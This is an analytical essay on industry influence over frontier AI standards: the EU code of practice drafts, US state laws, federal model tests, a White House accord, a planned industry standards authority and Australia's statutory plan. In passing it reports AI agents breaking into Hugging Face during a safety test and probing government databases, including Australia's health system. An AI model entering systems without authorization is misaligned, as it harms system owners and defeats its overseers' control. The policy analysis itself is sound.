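Discrimination is the clearest case of a change to the code matching a company request. In papers submitted to EU governments and obtained by Corporate Europe Observatory, Google and Microsoft argued in identical words that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" should be among the optional risks. The third draft moved it to that category, so a developer would have to consider it only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities.

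The identical wording shows that the two companies coordinated or copied from a common source. It does not prove that their papers caused the change, because the chairs may also have had a legal reason for it. The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, which could exclude discrimination, since a simple hiring program can discriminate too. Eight current and former members of the European Parliament rejected this kind of narrowing in their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the Commission's vice-president for technology. They argued that foreseeable negative effects were enough under the Act, without a further test of severity.

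The final text partly reversed this change. Developers must list possible systemic risks, drawing on examples that include discrimination, privacy and harm to democratic processes. They then decide which of these risks count as systemic for their model, but they must always treat cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and manipulation as systemic.

Safety researchers did better than rights groups because the risks that most concern researchers stayed on the mandatory list in every version. Several of the chairs had worked on these risks before, which fits Lall's view that whoever writes the first draft keeps an advantage. However, developers had little reason to object, because their own safety frameworks already covered weapons and cyberattacks. When several groups share a preference, they all appear successful, and preference attainment cannot show whose support mattered.

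### A loophole opens and closes

On outside evaluation, by contrast, the second draft mostly accommodated the developers. According to the chairs' notes, developers had objected that there were still few qualified evaluators, that the work might be unnecessary and onerous, and that a mandate might turn into a system of prior approval. Other participants wanted mandatory testing before release. Under that draft, a company whose new model broke into 30 of the 100 practice networks could have avoided outside evaluation by showing that a rival's model on the European market was equally dangerous.

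In the final text, that argument works only if the company knows the reference model well. The code presumes this for the company's own models, and for other models if the company has all the information needed for a full assessment, including their parameters. The new model must also score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that add no material risk. If the company's previous model broke into 15 networks, the new one would almost certainly need an outside evaluation for cyber risk.

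The improvement began in the third draft, which made it harder for developers to exempt themselves from outside assessment. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, welcomed those changes but criticised the draft for narrowing the range of risks and weakening protection for whistleblowers. The stricter rule remained after the closed final stage, when American companies reportedly had privileged access. This suggests that their access did not decide everything, since the rule would have been an obvious one to weaken.

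Developers can still skip the required evaluation if they search early and find no qualified evaluator, for instance after a public call open for 20 business days. They must then treat the missing evaluation as an additional source of uncertainty. The code also calls for evaluators to have "adequate" access, which can include a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. It suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations. But it doesn't define adequate access precisely, and the developer initially controls that access.

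More importantly for the companies, an outside evaluator cannot block a release. The developer makes the decision but has to explain whether and how the evaluator's findings affected it. The developer's control over the release is why the timing of the safety report mattered. The first draft would have had developers send the report to the AI Office before deciding to release a model. Developers worried that this would look like a request for approval, and the chairs gave that as their reason for moving the deadline to the day of release. Developers may have been willing to accept more outside testing because they kept control of the release.

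Researchers also gained protections and access after a model's release. The second draft suggested letting them publish their findings after 60 days' notice. In the final text, developers may normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days, or about six weeks, and must not retaliate against researchers who follow the rules. Developers must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, though they choose the evaluators by their own published criteria. This was another gain that met little political opposition, as the chairs noted that few respondents had objected to the original version.

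### When the law explains the change

The rules on publication look like a clear victory for developers, who told the chairs that publishing safety reports was too burdensome and went beyond the Act. The final text reduced the duty to publishing a summary, with commercial secrets removed, and only where publication is necessary for dealing with systemic risks. A company that thinks publication is unnecessary can argue this to the AI Office without the public seeing the report.

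But the developers' legal objection had merit. The Act requires them to document their testing for the authorities, but not to publish safety reports. A code that explains how to comply with a law is an odd place to add a new duty, and careful lawyers might have removed the requirement to publish without any lobbying. The drafts don't show how much the legal argument and the lobbying each contributed to its removal.

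Whistleblower protection is a similar case. The second draft had a separate commitment on it, but the final chapter does not. Removing it was not a large loss, because it mainly restated duties under an EU directive that applies anyway. The final chapter mentions the directive and gives non-retaliation as one example of a healthy risk culture.

Legal copying can also make a text stricter. The final code sets these deadlines for a first report on a serious incident:

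- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

Three of the four new deadlines correspond to ones the Act already set for high-risk systems. Respondents had supported incident reporting from the start and mostly wanted it to be clearer, so the new deadlines are poor evidence that safety groups overcame opposition.

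Another weakness is that the requests are only partly known. The chairs' notes summarise hundreds of responses in a few sentences, and the campaigners who released the lobbying papers selected them to make a case. The five provisions are also not a random sample, so their outcomes (three gains for developers, one for their critics and one for both) do not show who gained more from the code as a whole.

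### The thresholds nobody seems to have fought over

Preference attainment can only measure influence over points that somebody disputed. In every version of the code, developers define their own levels of risk, including the level they consider unacceptable. This is one of the most important choices in the code, but it is almost absent from the chairs' notes. The approach follows the safety frameworks that companies had been writing since 2023, and the Ada Lovelace Institute observed that the third draft drew largely on companies' existing practices and voluntary promises.

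The second draft came closest to setting a common limit. It called for risk levels to be defined on "a fixed and comparable scale" across companies where possible, and for companies to follow any AI Office guidance on what was unacceptable. The final provision on risk levels contains neither. It requires each developer to use measurable levels, justify them, add a safety margin, and not proceed if it judges the risk unacceptable, so one developer could still withhold a model at 20 break-ins and another at 60.

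The chairs did not record a request to drop the common scale. Developers may have asked for this in a workshop, or the chairs may have decided that nobody yet knew how to build such a scale. Lall's argument about timing fits either possibility better than preference attainment does, because the companies had supplied the basic design before drafting began. However, the code lets the AI Office see an unredacted copy of each framework and challenge the developer's justification, a check that the original frameworks lacked.

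### Copyright and the threat not to sign

A non-profit source who followed the negotiations said developers fought hardest over copyright, and that their resistance to outside evaluation was "nothing compared to" it. The second draft would have required companies to check whether third-party datasets complied with copyright, but the third required only a reasonable effort to obtain adequate information. Authors and publishers lost ground even though they had their own associations and, unlike the general public, concentrated interests that gave them good reason to organise.

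One explanation is that developers could refuse to sign. The code is voluntary, and Meta's top lobbyist said early on that the company would not sign without significant changes. Google also cast doubt on its participation. A civil society participant told the investigators that the code would be "a joke" without the companies, and that the organisers wanted to concede enough to get signatures.

The strength of such a threat depends on the company's alternatives to following the code. Suppose following the code costs a developer €40 million a year, and proving compliance another way costs €50 million. The developer should sign, and the drafters could add up to €10 million of requirements before it would refuse. If leaving the European market would cost only €30 million in lost profit, the threat to leave is credible, and the drafters have to remove at least €10 million of requirements to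 keep the company. The drafters did not know the real figures, and every company had a reason to make its alternatives sound attractive.

The signatures show that some threats were more serious than others. Amazon, Google and Microsoft signed, according to EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice* (2025). OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral also signed. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright chapter an overreach. No major Chinese developer had signed by January 2026, according to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

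Google's signature suggests that its doubts were at least partly a bargaining position, although it might have refused a stricter text. The concessions were not enough for Meta, which had complained most loudly and refused to sign. Meta had already withheld some models from Europe. xAI evidently found only the safety chapter acceptable. This supports the source's view that developers considered copyright the greater threat, and it may explain why the outside-evaluation rule survived.

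Companies that refuse to sign must still comply with the Act. Meta and the Chinese developers have to show by other means that they comply, and xAI has to do so for transparency and copyright. The Commission has said that companies outside the code can expect more requests for information. It also had leverage against the companies' threats, because it could have imposed common rules of its own if the code had failed altogether. Critics can also judge companies by a code those companies never signed. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) uses the code's rule on outside evaluation to assess several developers, including Meta and three Chinese companies.

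### A year of grace and four months of enforcement

The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, approved the code in August 2025. CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation* (2025) reports that the two members who led the Parliament's working group on the Act had welcomed the final text. The Act's rules on general-purpose models took effect on August 2, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. It promised to treat signatories that fell short of the code in that year as acting in good faith. Providers of models already on the market when the rules took effect have until August 2027 to comply.

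Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No fine or recall appears to have become public by early December 2026. Four months is a short time for an investigation, so this is weak evidence of leniency. Companies may also have changed their behaviour after private conversations with the AI Office, which receives the full safety reports in confidence.

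Companies get another chance to soften a rule when it is enforced, as Andrew Walter argued about finance. Much of the code depends on words such as "adequate", "appropriate" and "necessary", and the AI Office will work out what they mean in exchanges with a few developers that know far more about their models than it does. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, warn that the discretion left to developers and industry's part in setting standards could weaken the Act's constraints on AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. They also doubt that governments have invested enough in the expertise needed to enforce the rules. Oueslati had criticised the drafting of the code in an article a year earlier, so the two articles are not fully independent assessments.

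The code may also be temporary. In all three drafts, the chairs described it as a possible bridge to harmonised standards for general-purpose models. If the Commission requests such standards, the work will probably go to bodies like CEN and CENELEC. The rights groups and safety researchers who read every draft of the code could then see a working text only if a national standards body admitted them.

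## Standards in the United States in 2026: state laws, a voluntary accord and an industry body

The EU's code of practice adds detail to duties that a law had already created. US federal law imposes no comparable duties on frontier developers, so in 2026 American standards came from laws in three states, unpublished federal tests and agreements among the companies.

### What three state laws leave to others

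California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a large frontier developer's published safety framework to explain how the developer incorporates "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The law does not list which documents count or specify who decides that a practice has industry consensus. ISO/IEC 42001 is clearly an international standard. The briefs of the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, are the obvious candidates for consensus practice. A developer can therefore meet part of its legal duty by citing a document that its own staff helped to write.

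*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains the thinking behind the law. California trusts companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies then check their claims. One aim is to collect evidence for later laws. Companies therefore gain more by writing their practices early, because the state will know most about the practices that developers have already adopted. Some of the report's contributors have since joined developers or the state government: Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar went to Anthropic, Dean Ball to OpenAI, and Michael Chen to California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53.

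SB 53 inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to the same report. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, the first such state requirement, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

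The result of an audit depends on the criteria the auditor uses. As with ISO/IEC 42001, a developer whose model breaks into 60 of the 100 practice networks would pass an audit against its own limit of 70 but fail one against an outside limit of 20. By 2028, the people who write the audit criteria and decide who is qualified to audit could affect the result more than Illinois legislators did.

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), a white paper published in June, proposes annual "procedural" audits of whether a company followed its own framework. Audits against common standards would follow once those standards exist. Companies could respond to the findings before the auditor finished the report, which would go confidentially to a new industry-funded regulator. Confidentiality would protect trade secrets and details useful to attackers, but the public would not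 see the evidence that California hopes to collect.

The state laws may not last. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order aimed at blocking state AI regulation. Google wants the federal government to lead on national security matters. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes broad federal pre-emption, which would override state laws.

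### Federal tests with unknown criteria

In early June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. The order called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and stated that it did not create a licensing requirement, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

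On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The company then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their return without established rules (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, at first limited its GPT-5.6 model to partners the government had vetted. By August the advocacy group ARI (2026) was saying that the administration regularly prevented releases "based on unspecified criteria". In November The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that officials still would not disclose details.

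The state law SB 53 is public but sets no limit on what a model may be able to do. Federal officials evidently do apply some limit in their tests, but a developer whose model breaks into 40 practice networks can't find out in advance whether they will object.

Mattli and Woods expect closed settings of this kind to favour the regulated companies, yet Anthropic lost its best products for weeks. This counts against their theory but doesn't refute it, because the government was acting on two models rather than writing a standard, it was already in a dispute with Anthropic, and security agencies are themselves a well-placed interest. The episode also gave every developer a commercial reason to want written rules. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, called it "a bit of a wake-up call".

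### How far demand widened

In Mattli and Woods's theory, broad demand requires information about the harm, entrepreneurs who can organise the public, and shared ideas about what to do. Events in 2026 improved the first two much more than the third.

Several of these events involved AI agents that entered systems without authorization. During a safety test, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. OpenAI's agents also spent months probing government databases, including Australia's national healthcare system, according to *Incumbent Advantage*, from the newsletter AI Central. On September 29 the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

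Employees added to the pressure. In September Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", and Bilal Chughtai, formerly of Google DeepMind, voiced similar fears, The Straits Times reported. In October three OpenAI researchers said the company had fired them, and complained that fear and unclear rules were holding back safety work. In the poll cited earlier, 79 percent of Americans had already ranked AI safety above having frontier models. After large Democratic gains in the November midterm elections, *‘Beyond our control’* in The Business Times described safety legislation as more likely.

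More unusually, the companies also asked for restraint. On September 12, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower improvement in AI capabilities, and Hassabis, Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported the idea. On November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed federal legislation and announced that Anthropic had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded within hours by proposing limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

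People were far better informed by December than they had been in January. But the theory concerns whether they know how capture harms them, and the incidents showed only that agents can get out of control. There were hardly any standards at the time for companies to have weakened. Much of the detail also came from journalists and the companies. The Australian government called the disclosure of the intrusion there inadequate, and the American testing centre had stopped publishing its assessments.

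There were many entrepreneurs. Former employees brought technical knowledge, foundations brought money, and some members of Congress supported the cause. Yet the best-known advocates of restraint ran the companies that new rules would bind. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest can't be aligned, and notes that he was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's public share sale. The sale raised $81.3 billion on November 19. On the other side, a six-week delay is a serious disadvantage when American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart, although Anthropic continued smaller-scale research.

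The condition of shared ideas was the furthest from being met.

| Who | What they proposed | Who would hold the power |
|---|---|---|
| Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders | A permanent ban on superintelligent AI | Congress |
| Amodei | Compulsory tests, outside evaluators inside companies, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build its successor | The federal government, which could block a model |
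| OpenAI, in its June blueprint | A federal framework that builds on the government's testing centre | The federal government |
| Hassabis | Testing before release, voluntary at first | An industry-funded body under federal oversight |

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that some safety experts thought even Amodei's plan would fail to stop the most dangerous advances. The developers agreed with one another more than their critics did. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all wanted outside scrutiny before release and a US-led body that could set standards, certify compliance and restrict dangerous models. The concern in the theory is that an unorganised public faces an organised industry, and in 2026 the industry had more of a common plan than the public side, even though more voices spoke for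 the public than before.

### The accord of September 29

On September 29 the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the 308-word White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump extracted it from the companies, while AI Central attributes the accord's framework to the companies. Neither account names the person or office that drafted the text.

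The accord asks each company for four layers of control:

1. It monitors its models' capabilities during training and deployment.
2. An internal team verifies that the company is following its safety procedures.
3. An independent external auditor checks the company.
4. A committee of the board oversees the whole process.

According to AI Central, the accord's text uses "should" throughout, sets no deadlines, names no auditors and has no consequences for a company that ignores it. A developer whose model broke into 60 practice networks could record the figure, have its own team and an outside auditor confirm it, report it to the board and still release the model. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The Cato Institute argued that courts and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might give it some legal effect, but only after something had gone wrong.

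AI Central's further claim that every frontier developer already had such controls is overstated. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had "weak teeth" and sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits. If all six signatories hired an independent auditor, the third layer would be a real change for some of them.

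The accord demands less than Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly requested that same month, which is more puzzling under capture theory. The two companies may have asked for strict rules because they knew the administration would refuse, or the White House and the signatories that disliked new regulation, such as Nvidia, may have blocked stricter terms. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start" and two months later asked for binding legislation, which fits the second explanation a little better.

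The accord's suggestion that its four measures "may make sense to codify into laws and regulations" could have the greatest effect. If Congress acts on it, the signatories will have a head start in meeting the law's requirements. David Robinson, who had recently resigned from a leading role on OpenAI's safety team, said the accord was "no substitute for hard law" (Los Angeles Times, *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*, 2026).

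### How the industry body lost its federal supervisor

The plan for a standards body began as a plan for supervised self-regulation. Its model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. The firms fund FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), oversees it. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) traces the idea from Thomas's own proposal in April to Google's white paper in June, which named it a "frontier AI regulatory organization".

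Hassabis published the best-known version, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on July 14. A body under federal oversight would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored high enough on them would count as frontier. At first, developers would voluntarily share these models up to 30 days before release, for tests of dangerous cyber and biological abilities and signs of deception. Once the tests had been shown to work, frontier models would have to pass them before release in the United States. The rules would cover foreign and open models but exempt start-ups and academics below the frontier. The body could also coordinate a slowdown.

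Hassabis had spent months briefing the administration and rival developers. Within days Altman, Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella had praised the plan. Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) reports that Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks, who usually opposes anything like licensing, also praised it and preferred it to direct government regulation. Bloomberg then reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a government version, which would report to the SEC.

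That version stalled. The most detailed account of what followed is 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, which relays reporting by The Information. The White House had drafted an executive order, but Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed the idea. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, adds that the draft lacked support inside the administration. Officials then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

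The three companies had begun discussing a standards body before Amodei's September essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the joint work on September 15. On September 24, The Information reported that the body was tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and would have no government oversight.

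### What the authority would do

According to 李, the working group has given the authority four main tasks: support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, spell out how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and accredit independent auditors. Accrediting auditors would connect the authority to the Illinois law if the state accepted its accreditation.

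It is undecided whether the authority would test models itself and how it would divide the work with the government's testing centre. Some members of the working group think the centre lacks the resources for increasingly complex tests and want to supplement its work.

Names under discussion for chief executive, chair or scientific adviser included:

- Sriram Krishnan, a former AI policy adviser to Trump
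- Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden
- Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state
- David Friedberg, an entrepreneur and venture capitalist
- Beth Barnes, the founder of the testing non-profit METR, as a possible scientific adviser
- Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises the government's testing centre, as another possible scientific adviser

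The working group had not approached everyone on the list, so the list is better evidence of what kind of leader the companies wanted than of who will lead. Several people on it would bring political standing. Christiano knows the subject well but has a formal tie to one of the companies.

The authority would set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. Meta and many open-source developers would probably fall outside the first round, though they could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough. The membership rules are unsettled, and the companies have not said how they would share the cost or what would happen to a member that failed a test.

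The authority had probably not launched by December 5, 2026. The companies were aiming for the end of 2026 or early 2027, and no reliable report of a launch has followed. The September accord set up no organisation. Executives from several developers attended the launch of the Dumfries House Principles for AI, which King Charles III hosted on December 4, but that event did not create the authority either. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) describes the principles as industry-backed guidelines that are not meant to shape a future regulatory system. Hassabis, their most prominent supporter in technology, stopped running Google's AI work in August and now chairs Google DeepMind.

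### What the FINRA comparison leaves out

| | FINRA | Hassabis's July proposal | The planned authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for brokerage firms | Voluntary testing at first, later a condition of release | Undecided |
| Supervisor | The SEC | The federal government | None |
| Force of its rules | Legally binding, with appeals to the SEC and then the courts | Binding only after the trial stage | Not announced |
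| Board | 12 public governors and 10 from industry | A majority of independents | Not announced |
| Money | Industry | Mostly industry | Not announced |
| Who defines its scope | Congress and the SEC | The body itself | The authority itself |

The lack of a supervisor matters most. The SEC can "abrogate, add to, and delete from" the rules of the bodies it oversees. Thomas argues that without such pressure, a self-regulator's best strategy is to write only the minimum. Companies have a reason to draft a serious rule if the supervisor might otherwise write it for them. Concurrent enforcement powers have the same effect, because the government can enforce the rules itself if the self-regulator ignores violations.

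Under a FINRA-like system, a developer whose model exceeded the limit of 20 break-ins could contest the finding before the body's board, then the supervisor, then a federal court, but could not ignore it. Under a private authority with no powers, the developer could resign from the body. Resigning would do some harm to its reputation and perhaps lose it customers who insist on certified models. That harm may or may not be greater than the harm from a delayed release.

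Supervision does not guarantee that fraud will be caught either. FINRA, its predecessor and the SEC all examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage firm, but none of them detected his Ponzi scheme, the largest in American history.

Funding is another weak point. If three companies each paid a third of a $150 million budget, one that disliked a ruling could leave and withdraw its $50 million. Thomas would instead collect a levy from the companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers. A single developer could then do little damage to the budget.

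In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy propose a sharper separation, in which AI companies would not fund the writing of safety specifications at all. They compare industry-funded testing to credit rating, where the issuer of a security pays the agency that rates it. Agencies gave top ratings to many of the securities that failed in the financial crisis. Under the proposal, industry would pay for shared testing tools through multi-year agreements that also guaranteed access to unreleased models, and institutions with a public purpose would run the evaluations.

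The critics also doubt that a public majority on the board is enough. Nguyen and colleagues mention worries about "composition drift", in which the public representatives' conflicts of interest change and the board slowly moves away from the public's priorities. The difficulty with their own design is that it depends on finding a donor or legislature willing to pay for the specifications every year. Nominally neutral money for AI safety also often comes from foundations with strong views on the subject.

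### Speed, knowledge and the charge of a cartel

The developers' best argument is speed. Hassabis proposes revising the tests about every quarter, which would allow eight updates in the two years ISO might need for one standard. The body would first write tests with the developers and later add secret ones, so that companies couldn't train their models to pass them. Google adds that a private body could pay market salaries. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer earns about $1 million a year, so the government testing centre's entire $10 million budget would pay for about ten.

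On September 13, Aidan Gomez of Cohere, a smaller developer, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. According to the newsletter AI Central, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has publicly described the companies' safety campaign as a moat that uses compliance costs to keep out competitors. AI Central is not a neutral source, since it makes the same accusation, but Ferguson's view matters because the FTC enforces antitrust law. The commission is also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others over how they disclosed and contained their agents' behaviour.

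In 1978 a society of engineers argued before the Supreme Court that it had to ban competitive bidding because low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected the ban, holding that competitors may not decide among themselves that competition is dangerous. An agreement between AI developers to slow down would face this precedent, but one on how to count break-ins would be much easier to defend because it limits nobody's output.

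Another case began in 1980, when the National Fire Protection Association, a private body, was about to change its safety code to allow plastic tubing for electrical wires in buildings. Makers of steel tubing recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the change, which failed by 394 votes to 390. In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that one of the steel companies could be liable under antitrust law, even though many governments wrote the association's code into law. The judges stressed that the company had an economic interest in the result and had packed the meeting.

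Congress reduced these risks in 2004 for standards organisations that are open, balance different interests and allow appeals. But the protection covers the organisation but not the participating companies, and a body that three developers control might not qualify. Federal supervision would offer stronger protection, since courts have often exempted conduct that the SEC actively oversees from antitrust law. When the planned authority lost its supervisor, it also lost its clearest protection against Gomez's charge. Thomas suggests that Congress create an exemption for safety coordination, or that the president sponsor a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which can shield participants from antitrust claims.

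Some critics object to the scope of the standards rather than to who profits. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* argues that Google is helping to define what counts as an AI problem. The special regulator Google proposes would handle threats to national security and public safety, while existing law, with some amendments, would cover jobs, privacy and children's use of chatbots. A body with that remit could write excellent tests for weapons without ever considering hiring tools that reject older applicants.

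### Private regulators with a public licence

Another school of thought accepts that private experts should write the rules but wants the government to license them. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, developed the idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Under their proposal, the government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of serious incidents. Several private regulators compete to achieve it, each with its own methods, and every developer must buy the services of one. The government withdraws the licence of any regulator whose clients miss the target.

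Amodei borrowed part of this for his November proposals. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), government agencies or licensed independent organisations would test models, and the government could ban the release of any that were too dangerous.

One objection is that developers will choose the most lenient regulator. Suppose a strict regulator has five clients that each pay $10 million a year, and could win a sixth by being lenient with everyone. Its income would rise from $50 million to $60 million, but it would lose all of it if the government noticed and withdrew its licence. If the probability of being caught is p, leniency brings in an average of 60 × (1 − p) million dollars, which is less than $50 million only if p is greater than one-sixth.

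The government must therefore be able to detect lax oversight, so it still needs to understand the tests, even though licensing reduces its need to write them. It can detect lax oversight fairly well when failures are frequent, as with small intrusions, because a bad regulator's clients will soon have more of them. But when the risk is a catastrophe that might happen once in twenty years, a lax regulator can look as good as a careful one for most of that time.

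### Barriers to rivals and weak rules

People who worry about capture in the United States fear two different outcomes. Gomez and Ferguson think large developers will get rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, while Robinson and Karpf think the companies will get rules that hardly bind them. Both groups could find the same standard suspicious, so it helps to say in advance what each would expect to see.

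| Evidence | Barriers to rivals | Weak rules |
|---|---|---|
| Models that fail the test | Mostly those of outsiders | Almost none |
| Independent testers' view of the limit | Stricter than safety requires | Laxer than safety requires |
| Cost of compliance | Heavy for small firms and light for members | Light for everyone |
| What members requested during drafting | Wide scope, more paperwork | High limits, more exceptions |

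Suppose three members' models break into 12, 15 and 18 practice networks and a rival's open model breaks into 25. A limit of 20 would pass every member's model and block the rival's. Only testers independent of both sides can determine whether that limit is a barrier to competition or the right limit. They would need the members' results from before the vote to see whether the members had picked a number just above their own scores.

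Rules can also have both faults. A standard that required a $30 million audit every year but set no limit on break-ins would burden a start-up and leave the public no safer. The accord's four layers would come close to this if Congress made them compulsory for every developer without adding limits or penalties.

The evidence so far supports the fear that the rules will be too weak more than the fear that they will keep out smaller developers. The accord has no penalties, the authority has no announced powers, and companies' frameworks sometimes lack numerical limits. No smaller developer has yet had to comply with anything the authority wrote, and both Hassabis's plan and the state laws exempt most small companies. Zuckerberg's and Huang's opposition is weak evidence for either fear. Meta might fear its rivals' rules, but it might equally dislike all rules, and Nvidia sells more chips when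 more companies train models.

The fear about barriers is that Meta and the open-source developers may be absent while the founders choose the benchmarks, and then have to meet those benchmarks once their models improve. Thomas, who supports the idea, sees an incentive in this, because early participants would gain "first-mover advantage in setting norms likely to persist through formal recognition". This is the advantage that concerns Lall. Thomas would let the supervisor decide which companies the rules cover, because members would otherwise set the boundary to suit themselves, but the planned authority has no supervisor to do that.

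### Australia's statutory route

On November 10, 2026, Australia announced a different arrangement, partly because OpenAI's agents had intruded into one of its government health websites. According to Piper Alderman, the planned law would require every frontier developer operating in the country to maintain security controls, manage serious risks, publish its safety framework, allow independent evaluation and report incidents quickly. A new regulator would enforce these duties, with technical expertise from the Australian AI Safety Institute.

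| | The planned American authority | Australia's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the duties | Three developers, perhaps joined by others | Parliament |
| Whom they bind | Members | Every frontier developer operating in the country |
| Outside evaluation | Support for it, in a form not yet settled | A legal duty to allow it |
| Failure to comply | No announced consequence | Significant penalties |
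| Stage in early December 2026 | Not launched | Announced, with no published bill |

A parliamentary vote gives latecomers a chance to overturn what the first participants wrote. According to Lall, timing matters less when they have that chance. The government accepted the 18 recommendations from a review of the intrusion. One was to consider compulsory reporting, with deadlines, of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents caused by agents. Such a requirement would entitle at least one government to the information that outsiders lacked in 2026.

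Australia has less leverage than the United States, since a developer could threaten to withhold its newest model from a market of 28 million people. The plan also leaves definitions, thresholds and a starting date for later. Companies would have to respond to updated standards as the technology changes, but the announcement does not specify who will write the updates. Australia's institute could do it, perhaps with its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) offers the British institute's expertise to an industry-wide effort without seeking to impose requirements. If the American authority is operating by then, its documents may be the most detailed available, and an Australian regulator short of engineers would have good reason to copy them.
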